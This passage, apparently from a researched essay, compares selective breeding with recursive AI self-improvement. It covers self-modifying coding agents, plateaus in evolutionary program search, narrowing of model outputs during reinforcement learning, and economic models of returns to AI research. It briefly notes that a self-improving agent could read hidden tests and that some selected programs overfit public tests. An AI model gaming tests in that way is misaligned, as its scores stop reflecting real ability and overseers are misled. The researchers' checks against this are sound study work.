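The first premise holds better for some traits than for others. Broilers kept getting heavier, but the mice bred for running levelled off while they still had heritable variation, and racehorses have improved only slowly. An animal can gain weight by growing more of nearly everything, but to run far it needs both speed and endurance, and these conflicted in the mice.

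AI research ability partly resembles both. Like running, it depends on several skills working together, but developers can add memory or computing power without shrinking another part of the system. Nobody knows which resemblance matters more.

The second premise shows that useful combinations can exist, but not that a working body can support them. People have made the same argument about human intelligence, adding up the effects of many gene variants to predict scores far above those of anyone alive. Some of them concede that the size of the birth canal or the brain's energy needs would limit intelligence before it reached that level. AI systems don't face those constraints, but they may have others that nobody has found yet.

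The third premise is plausible but hard to measure. Nobody has a list of all the useful design choices, and their benefits may not add up. AI also has no natural equivalent of the standard deviation in a founding population, so the figure of 43 standard deviations from the maize can't be converted into a forecast. The argument is a good reason not to treat present ability as the limit, but we can't use it to estimate how much higher the limit is.

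### The argument from biological feedback

Biology can also seem to support the opposite conclusion. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that evolution also has feedback loops. A fitter species can become more numerous, which gives it more chances of a useful mutation, and evolution can change mutation rates and the way animals choose mates. Yet in billions of years, no such loop has led to runaway improvement. The essay infers that AI's feedback loop may also meet a limit, although it allows that AI could be the first exception.

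Its central point is that feedback may be too weak to sustain itself. If a manufacturer spends $5 million on a process that saves $300,000 a year, the savings can pay for more research, but the firm needs over 16 years to recover its money. Similarly, a better AI system may not speed up research enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next improvement.

The absence of runaway feedback loops in biology is limited evidence about whether AI self-improvement could run away. The essay takes the Earth's survival in its current form as proof that no process has ever run completely out of control, but a process could transform much of the world without being out of control by that standard. Biological and AI feedback loops also differ in strength. A larger population produces more mutations, but each is no more likely to be beneficial, while a more capable AI system may choose its changes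 better.

Even if AI self-improvement does meet a limit, AI may improve a great deal first. The essay notes that the first half of an S-shaped curve looks just like exponential growth. Suppose a quantity grows along such a curve towards a ceiling 1,000 times its present level. After five doublings, its growth rate would have fallen by only about 3%, which ordinary variation in the data could easily hide. The rate would not halve until after about nine doublings. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly models strong enough feedback as amplifying progress, without implying that growth continues forever. The biological record can't show how large or rapid the rise in AI would be before a plateau.

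## Do automated search and self-training loops reach plateaus?

Some AI systems already work much like breeders. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes one, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches for programs that solve mathematical problems. A language model alters some of the better programs found so far, and an automatic evaluator scores the results. Loops like this can run for dozens or hundreds of rounds, so researchers can test directly whether progress stops and why.

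### A loop that rewrites its own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people want to use. The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same method to itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one coding agent, which consisted of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and some code that let it run commands and edit files. The agent could rewrite this code but not the model. Each round had five steps:

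1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The most promising agents attempt a further 140.
5. Any agent that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

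The choice of parent is partly random. An agent's chance is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working offspring it already has. If neither has offspring, an agent that solves 50% of tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%. Once the better agent has ten offspring, the two are almost equally likely. Breeders spread reproduction in a similar way when they keep one son and one daughter from every mating.

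After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from real software projects. The original agent solved 20%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the loop on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, and tested three simpler versions of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
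| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Because the system kept an archive, it could build on agents that looked unpromising at first, and one bad change didn't have to hold back everything after it. The best agent's line of descent included two drops in score, at rounds 4 and 56.

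When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. When improved agents made the changes instead, scores were 10 or 11 points higher, and the share of new agents that could still edit code rose from 32.5% to 51.3%. This is small-scale evidence of the feedback that breeding lacks. The evidence is limited because each version seems to have had only one run on SWE-bench Verified, where a run took about two weeks. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

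Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer run would have kept improving. They expect the fixed language model to limit progress, and one test supports this. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent's code solved 59.5% of tasks, while the original code solved 19%. The code could evidently do more with a better model, much as the quail could grow more on better feed. But the code the loop developed on Polyglot beat the original by only about a point when Zhang and colleagues ran it with either Claude model.

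Later systems change other parts of the loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of how productive all of an agent's descendants are, much as a breeder judges a bull by his daughters. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

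### Flat stretches in program search

Long flat stretches are normal in program search. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each, across four systems. Most runs found one big improvement and then little else. The typical run found its best program about halfway through on competitive programming problems and three quarters of the way through on mathematical ones. That program was usually four to six changes away from the starting one, so most rounds contributed nothing to it.

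These flat stretches often left room for improvement. The researchers took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted only their numerical settings, using a standard tuning method and 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the result equalled or beat the best program from the whole run. In one geometry problem, the score rose from 0.521 to 0.886. As with the Edinburgh mice, a different method could produce further gains after progress had stalled.

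### Proposals that stop being new

A loop can stall because the language model keeps proposing the same things. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied this by removing selection. They asked a model to make 300 successive changes to a short program for moving around a grid, and every valid result became the starting point for the next change. They counted the distinct programs and structures that appeared. Two programs had the same structure if they differed only in details such as turning left instead of right.

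In 150 trials, a small Gemini model produced a median of about 10 structures, and fewer than 20 in 87% of trials. An older method, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, produced about 143, so the programming language allowed far more variety than the model produced. In one trial, the model alternated between two programs for most of the 300 steps.

The wording of the request made a large difference. The model averaged 140 structures over 30 trials when asked for "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 when asked for "a small mutation". Results also varied by model. In one trial Claude Sonnet 4 never left its first structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced as many as 225 structures and could go 300 steps without repeating a program. Gurkan and colleagues ran each model only once per request, so a ranking of models would be unreliable, but reasoning increased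 variety in both models they tested with and without it.

The genetic counterpart is low mutational variance (V_M), which also leaves selection with little new to choose from, but the causes differ. Useful mutations are rare in animals because most random changes don't help, whereas a language model returns to forms that its training has made likely. Researchers can also prompt a model for bolder changes, an option breeders don't have with mice.

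These trials had no selection, so they show how a loop could stall but not that one did. Pelleriti and colleagues found similar repetition in loops with selection. In the typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share grew during 118 of 121 runs. Some of the repetition may be useful, since undoing a bad change restores old code.

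The systems also spent much of their effort on unpromising changes. They most often adjusted numerical settings, but a change was more likely to raise the score if it added an outside software library, made the program more efficient or altered its overall design.

### Selection that narrows a model's outputs

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by letting it attempt problems and making its successful attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the model can then concentrate on what has worked, so it tries fewer alternatives and finds fewer new successes, which narrows its attempts further. Researchers track this narrowing with entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. According to *R^3* (2026), Cui and colleagues found in 2025 that entropy falls early in training and that performance then levels off too soon.

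The risk is greater when nobody supplies the correct answers. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, studied TTRL, a method that has a model answer each problem many times and treats its most common answer as correct. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% and other wrong answers 25%. If each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer, the right answer's share falls below 3% after five rounds. The chance that the right answer appears at least once in 16 attempts drops from over 99% before training to about 35% after five rounds and about 1% after ten.

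Zhou and colleagues saw this happen in Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model they trained on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table gives the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts. In the last row, training also rewarded variety, as explained later in this section.

| Training | 2024, one attempt | 2024, 16 attempts | 2025, one attempt | 2025, 16 attempts |
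|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 32.4% | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| Majority vote | 16.7% | 16.7% | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| Majority vote with rewards for variety | 20.6% | 40.9% | 17.1% | 42.0% |

Training by majority vote improved the model's single attempts at the 2024 problems, but afterwards 16 attempts solved no more of them than one attempt did. The model had lost nearly all its useful variety on those problems. On the 2025 problems, which it hadn't trained on, it did worse than before with both one attempt and 16.

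The loss of variety in a model's answers resembles the loss of additive genetic variance (V_A) in a breeding population. The mechanism is largely the same, since each round of selection uses up variety that later rounds need. But a majority vote rewards an answer for being common, whereas a breeder who selects mice by weight does not favour a mouse because its genes are common. A model also rarely loses an answer completely, as a closed breeding line can lose a gene version, so even a very rare answer can become common again.

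Narrowing isn't inevitable or a reliable sign of a plateau. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that an early loss of entropy generally went with worse test results, and that adding a term to keep entropy up improved them. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance could keep improving without any loss of entropy, and that the relationship between the two varied greatly by task. Heritable variation was also an unreliable guide to progress in the running mice, which stopped improving while they still had it.

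### Scores that reward luck

In Hu and Tang's loops, models rewrote their own instructions, and noisy scores could make a stalled loop look successful. Hu and Tang started some loops from an already good instruction and ran them for 20 rounds on two tasks, classifying questions by type and classifying requests from bank customers. The table shows average gains in percentage points over four runs.

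| Task | Questions used for selection | Gain on those questions | Gain on unused questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question types | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Question types | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Bank requests | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Bank requests | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

With 16 questions, the loops appeared to gain more than 12 points but made no real progress. In four more runs of each loop, the small sets again greatly exaggerated progress, though the differences in real gain remained uncertain.

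The genetic counterpart is low heritability, and the first round works exactly as the breeder's equation describes. After that, the two processes differ. Offspring don't inherit their parents' luck, so a breeder sees the disappointing result in the next generation. But if a loop uses the same 16 questions every round, an instruction that happens to suit those questions keeps its high score.

This could also block real progress, because a better rewrite would have to beat an inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, but their experiments didn't isolate it. A loop's score may also keep rising after real improvement stops, whereas a flock's measurements level off.

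Larger systems have the same problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent gained 24 points over the original on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, but only 16.5 on the full benchmark. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs on hidden tests from programming contests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a program's public score rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

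### A benchmark that wears out

Adding questions to a test reduces the effect of luck on scores, but it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. When a loop selects on a test score, real ability improves only as a correlated response, like a trait the breeder doesn't select for. If the score and real ability had equal heritability and a genetic correlation of 0.5, ability would improve half as fast as the score, in standard deviations. The correlation may also weaken over time, as it can between two traits in a breeder's index.

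SWE-bench Verified is an example of a score that is no longer useful. Each task gives an agent a software project's code and a description of a problem, then runs tests on the agent's solution. OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

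Remembering a solution raises the score without improving ability, while a faulty test that rejects correct solutions can create an artificial plateau. If a tenth of the tests were faulty in this way, an agent that solved every problem correctly would score only 90%. After that, a loop could raise the score only by learning to satisfy the faulty tests.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain on this benchmark was probably not just an artefact of selecting agents on it. The language model stayed the same, so any solutions it had memorised could also have helped the original agent. The best agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used to select it, compared with 14.2% for the original. However, the model proposing improvements could read the hidden tests for failed tasks. Zhang and colleagues checked the agents' changes by hand and found no sign of hard-coded answers.

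### Restarting a stalled loop

Rewarding variety can reverse the narrowing of a model's outputs. Zhou and colleagues kept the majority vote but gave higher rewards to unusual reasoning. Responses that agreed with the majority received between 0.5 and 1, and the rest received between −1 and −0.5, so a response that disagreed could never outrank one that agreed, however unusual its reasoning. The researchers also added a term to maintain entropy and let rare, highly rewarded responses become common more quickly.

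The model's outputs narrowed at first, as they did under plain majority voting, but entropy and accuracy later recovered together. In another run, the researchers measured the share of problems with a wrong majority answer that had at least one correct response. Between training steps 40 and 105, this share rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with the new rewards but fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with majority voting alone. The new method kept more correct answers available for later rounds to select, just as giving extra weight to rare favourable gene versions in breeding simulations keeps more of them available for later generations.

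The most useful measure depended on the training problems. With a broader set of mathematics problems, removing the novelty reward cut the model's 16-attempt score on the 2024 competition from 43.2% to 27.0%. With only the 30 competition problems, removing the entropy term did more damage. When an answer key replaced the majority vote, the same three measures also raised single-attempt accuracy on the two competitions by 8.5 and 7.1 points, so even selection on correct answers can discard useful variety.

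*AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes program-search systems that preserve variety by keeping archives of varied programs, rejecting candidates too similar to existing ones, or running separate populations with occasional migration between them. When progress stalls, *ExpEvolve* (2026) prompts a model to identify what the eight best programs have in common, then gives more attention to programs without those features.

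Combining parts of different attempts can also help. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions that require facts from several documents. The questions were so hard that in 93% of cases every attempt in a group failed, which left ordinary reinforcement learning with nothing to reward. Their method splices, merges and trims attempts. It also divides each problem into smaller goals and checks each one separately, so a partly successful attempt gets some credit.

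| Training method for a model with 3 billion parameters | Questions answered correctly | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | – |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.1% | 64 s |
| With tree search, which only extends existing attempts | 4.3% | 382 s |
| With recombination and smaller goals | 9.1% | 309 s |

Extra computing time can't explain the whole improvement, because tree search used more computing time and achieved less. The model still answered fewer than one question in ten. Ordinary training had also failed from the start, so the result is weaker evidence about restarting a loop that had improved for a long time.

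In a separate test on logic puzzles, the model improved less without recombination. Without the smaller goals, it did about as well as with ordinary training, or worse. The mechanism resembles genetic recombination, and breeders face the same constraint, because crossing produces new combinations of genes but progress depends on identifying the good ones.

The method also improved ShinkaEvolve, a program-search system, running with GPT-5. The system searched for ways to fit circles into a square that made the sum of their radii as large as possible. The average sum over three runs rose from 2.478 to 2.623. AlphaEvolve's best was 2.635, with much more computing power.

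More reliable scoring sometimes helps, but it takes more tests. In Hu and Tang's main study, scoring each candidate on 256 questions instead of 16 raised the real gain on a question-classification task from 13.7 to 24.2 points for a small model, and from 14.0 to 20.4 for a larger one. It made no clear difference on school mathematics problems, where no loop gained much.

On a fixed budget, that drawback can cancel the benefit. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a program that improves instructions by keeping a pool of candidates. Its pool grew to only 9 candidates when it used 256 questions and to 91 when it used 16 questions, but the real gains were about the same. Breeders make a similar trade when they choose between measuring a few animals carefully and many animals roughly.

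Accepting only statistically significant improvements didn't help. Under this rule, Hu and Tang's loops rejected too many useful changes and finished 7.4 and 12.3 points behind on classifying questions. Testing only the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average exaggeration, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Like an unselected control flock, this test helps show whether a loop has really improved, but it doesn't restart the loop.

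### From small loops to frontier research

The limits of these loops are not estimates of the limits of frontier AI research. Most of the loops ran for 20 to 300 rounds on narrow tasks that a computer could score, and the training experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Many loops also kept the language model fixed, whereas frontier developers train new models, add computing power and change their methods and tests. A stalled loop is more like a closed line of mice than a breeding programme that can bring in new stock.

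The causes of the stalls may still matter at a larger scale, some more than others. Proposals could become less repetitive as models improve, since reasoning made them more varied. But more varied proposals aren't necessarily better. Hu and Tang found that stronger models did little to raise the share of rewrites that helped, though one stronger model increased the total gain on classifying questions.

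The narrowing of outputs is more directly relevant because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is a standard way to train leading reasoning models. Developers know about the problem and have ways to counter it, so it need not be a lasting limit. The small experiments can't show how well those remedies work in much longer training runs.

Noisy scores will affect any loop that chooses among candidates with a limited test, however capable the model. Detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many questions, so later, smaller improvements require more testing to confirm. This could be especially difficult in AI research, where testing an idea once may require training a model.

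None of these experiments tested the full feedback loop of recursive self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine came closest, because its improved agents made better changes to their own code. But the agents never trained a better model to replace the one they used.

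## Will AI research meet diminishing returns or bottlenecks?

AI forecasters have mostly studied recursive self-improvement with a model from economics that includes two opposing effects. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but better AI increases research effort.

### The returns-to-research model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to explain economic growth. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI in the form

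rate of improvement = δ × (research effort)^λ × A^(1 − β)

where A is the level of AI technology and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find, so each percentage gain in A takes more effort than the last. The two exponents give the returns to research, r = λ/β, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

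Suppose that AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed. Each time AI efficiency (A) doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles too. But if λ is 1, each doubling of A also takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Progress speeds up if that factor is less than 2, which means r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

The table follows three doublings, with the first taking 100 days.

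| Doubling | Effort per day | Effort needed, r = 0.7 | Time, r = 0.7 | Effort needed, r = 1.3 | Time, r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 100 | 100 days | 100 | 100 days |
| Second | 2 | 269 | 135 days | 170 | 85 days |
| Third | 4 | 725 | 181 days | 290 | 73 days |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. With r = 0.7, the work needed for each doubling grows faster than the workforce, and the tenth doubling would take nearly four years. With r = 1.3, the workforce grows faster, and doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 677 days. The model must stop being accurate before then.

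Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a case in which AI software is doubling every month when AI takes over all AI research. With r = 0.7, the software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year.

### Estimating r

While people still do most of the work, researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software performance by the growth rate of research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates of r from several fields in their March 2025 report for Forethought, mostly made by the research group Epoch AI.

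| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability, a type of logic problem | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure shows how rough the method can be. The median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives 4, but programming jobs are a poor measure of research on algorithms.

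Eth and Davidson put more weight on image recognition, where the estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They then allowed for two kinds of progress that the data left out. Improvements made after a model's main training might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might raise it by up to another factor of two. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, where researchers would have less computing power for experiments.

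These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they are more than large enough to move r across the threshold of 1. The underlying data also count researchers without accounting for differences in ability. Most of the AI studies measured the cost of training a system rather than the cost of running it, and the running cost determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can have. Computing power also grew throughout the period, so researchers may have been finding the easy ideas at each new scale. With fixed hardware, they would run out of new scales.

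Tadepalli's estimate uses more recent data and focuses on the computing power needed to run models. It combines four measures of how quickly this has fallen for a fixed task, which give an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by that of the second (0.92 by 0.86) gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also lists another recent estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

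Tadepalli's second condition for acceleration is that AI must both become cheaper to run and learn to do a growing share of research tasks. If it only became cheaper, progress would be limited by the tasks people still had to do, and if it only learned new tasks, the same computers would have to cover more work. The estimated return for this condition is 3.45, well above the required 1, but its interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

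Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but that figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of runaway progress. The figure depends most on how fast AI becomes more efficient, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

### Can researchers replace computing power?

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If a laboratory can test only 100 ideas a month, AI that proposes 1,000 will help only to the extent that it can pick out the 100 most worth testing. Computing power would then be a bottleneck, meaning that a shortage of it would hold back the whole research process.

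Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. They collected 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which firms increase computing power per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If it is above 1, one input can largely replace the other, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either increasingly limits progress.

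Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from two versions of the model. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted all the computing power used for research, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they counted the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the scale of its largest models. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

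The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of computing became much cheaper, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because the largest models grew so quickly. Meanwhile, firms spent a rising share of their budgets on computing. The unit price implies that they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, which suggests they could use it in place of staff. The experiment price implies that they were paying more for something they apparently couldn't do without.

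The elasticity changes how large r has to be:

- If it is above 1, progress accelerates when r exceeds 1, as in the basic model.
- If it is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research spending. With a third of spending on staff and two thirds on computing, the threshold is 3.
- If it is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

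Most of the estimates of r would pass the first test, but few would pass the second.

The data are too weak to choose between these cases. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every firm used one third as much for research as for training in every year, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The two sources may define research differently, but their ratios differ by a factor of 27. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it could badly distort the results if the true ratio had changed. The first version's elasticity also fell from 2.58 to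 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in another way.

Smaller experiments could relieve the bottleneck. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some of its properties from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. But if laboratories use the same efficiency gains to build more capable models, experiments on the most capable models may need as much computing power as before.

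Small tests can also miss the most useful ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If some improvements work only on large computers, software progress could slow when computing power stops growing. But researchers may have looked for improvements at large scale because they expected to have larger computers, and could have found others that work on smaller ones if they had needed them.

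A laboratory could test this directly by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of staff and computing power and comparing their progress. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such an experiment as evidence they would like to have. As a cheaper substitute, they suggested asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

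### Can the time per round keep shrinking?

In the earlier example with r = 1.3, infinitely many doublings fit into 677 days only because each takes less time than the last. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) examined whether that could happen when improvement comes in separate rounds. A better AI system can't speed up research until someone has designed it, trained it and put it to work. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

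He showed that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the gains add up without limit and the generation times add up to a finite total. If generations take 1 year, then ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If they take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the times still shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so only finitely many generations fit into any given period.

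If every round takes at least a week, even enormous gains per round can't produce infinite growth in a finite time. Suppose each round takes a month, and the first brings one doubling, the second two, the third four, and so on. The average time per doubling halves every month, yet after a year the system has gone through 4,095 doublings, which is a huge but finite number.

Generation time corresponds closely to L, the generation interval in the breeder's equation. Greater selection intensity, accuracy and genetic variation can all increase the gain from a round, but that gain is always finite. Annual gain could rise without limit only if L shrank towards zero. Dairy breeders greatly shortened L with genomic selection, but a calf still has to grow up before it can breed.

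AI systems have no fixed age of maturity, and unlike cattle they can help shorten their own generation time. For example, Eth and Davidson suggest that if training became 30 times as efficient, developers could cut training runs to a third of their length and still have a tenfold gain to use on larger models. But Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation time can shrink indefinitely. An AI system can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains from such changes to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to develop, and a new generation of chipmaking machinery can take decades.

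A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, but progress could still be extremely fast. If each round in the r = 1.3 example brought exactly one doubling and had to take at least 30 days, the rounds would stop getting shorter at the ninth. AI would then improve more than 4,000-fold a year until something else slowed it. Ord considers a similar sequence plausible, in which growth accelerates from human speed to machine speed, continues at a steady exponential rate, then levels off.

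Under the model's assumptions, an r of 1.3 this year shows that progress is accelerating, but his result means that it doesn't show how r or the generation time will change later. Forethought also expects r to fall as software approaches physical limits.

### How much is AI speeding up research now?

In 2025 Forethought cited an informal analysis which found that the cost of running language models of equal performance had halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021, or fallen roughly tenfold each year. Forethought attributes most of this fall to better software.

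If better software explained the whole tenfold fall, dividing by Tadepalli's growth rate for research staff would give an r of about 2.7. But costs also fall when chips improve or companies accept lower profits. After adjusting for hardware, Tadepalli's main source found that the computing cost of a fixed score on a graduate-level science test fell about 3.2-fold a year, which would imply an r of about 1.4. Even 1.4 may be too high for research, because developers can train models to do well on popular tests.

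These costs don't measure how much of the progress came from AI rather than people. To isolate AI's contribution, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raises the productivity of AI research. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point raised productivity by at least 15%.

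The actual productivity gain per point appears to be lower than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Around then, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have produced roughly a ninefold gain.

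This comparison is sensitive to both numbers. The calculation assumes an r of 1. With an r of 2, the threshold would drop to about 8%, below the reported gain. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, and technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point, which is below the threshold whether r is 1 or 2.

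Other measures show that AI's contribution is growing. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had increased 100-fold in six months. AI's effect on productivity is probably rising with each generation of models, so an average over the previous two years may understate its current effect.

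Cunningham and colleagues also count two sets of forecasts among the best evidence for acceleration. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more hardware, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help.

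Clark's forecast concerns when AI could take over research, not what would happen afterwards. A laboratory that works twice as fast reaches its next result in half the time whether r is 0.7 or 1.3, but r determines whether the laboratory can keep getting faster without more people or computing power.

### The sceptical case

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The first is that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence. The others are that ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, physical limits eventually constrain growth, and large increases in computing power may bring only modest increases in intelligence.

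Computer chips are one of Thorstad's main examples of ideas getting harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but sustaining that pace took about 18 times as much research by the end. This is good evidence for diminishing returns, but it does not imply an r below 1. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was roughly 5. Forethought estimates an r of 5 to 7 for hardware, although it thinks this may be too high.

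The argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine tenths of a program's running time can be reduced without limit but the last tenth can't be reduced at all, the program can become at most ten times as fast. The same is true of research if experiments or training take a tenth of the time and can't be sped up. To escape this limit, AI would have to shorten the experiments or training, or find a way to do without them.

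Cunningham and colleagues describe how the same problem could end a burst of progress. If training requires two processes of equal cost and AI can improve only one, even making that one free would only halve the total cost. Some improvements also have a low limit. A program that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed, much as a hen can't lay more than one egg a day. AI may currently be best at improvements that are easy to check, and these could run out before it becomes good at the rest.

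Physical limits have already slowed the improvement of chips. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new factories cost billions of dollars. These constraints matter less to an argument about software on fixed hardware. Software must have limits too, but nobody knows how far above present systems they are.

Thorstad's last argument is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. This argument depends on how one measures intelligence. Ord points out that these ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise means an exponential increase in a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. The choice of scale also mattered for the Illinois maize, whose steady gain in grams was a shrinking percentage gain. For self-improvement, the relevant scale is how much research a system can do, which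 a chess rating doesn't measure.

Thorstad's warning against extending a period of fast growth far into the future is better supported. World population grew so quickly for part of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and a United Nations projection shows the population levelling off at about 11 billion. AI now contributes much more to its own development than it did when Thorstad wrote, which makes a period of faster progress more likely but doesn't show how long it would last.

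### What breeding adds

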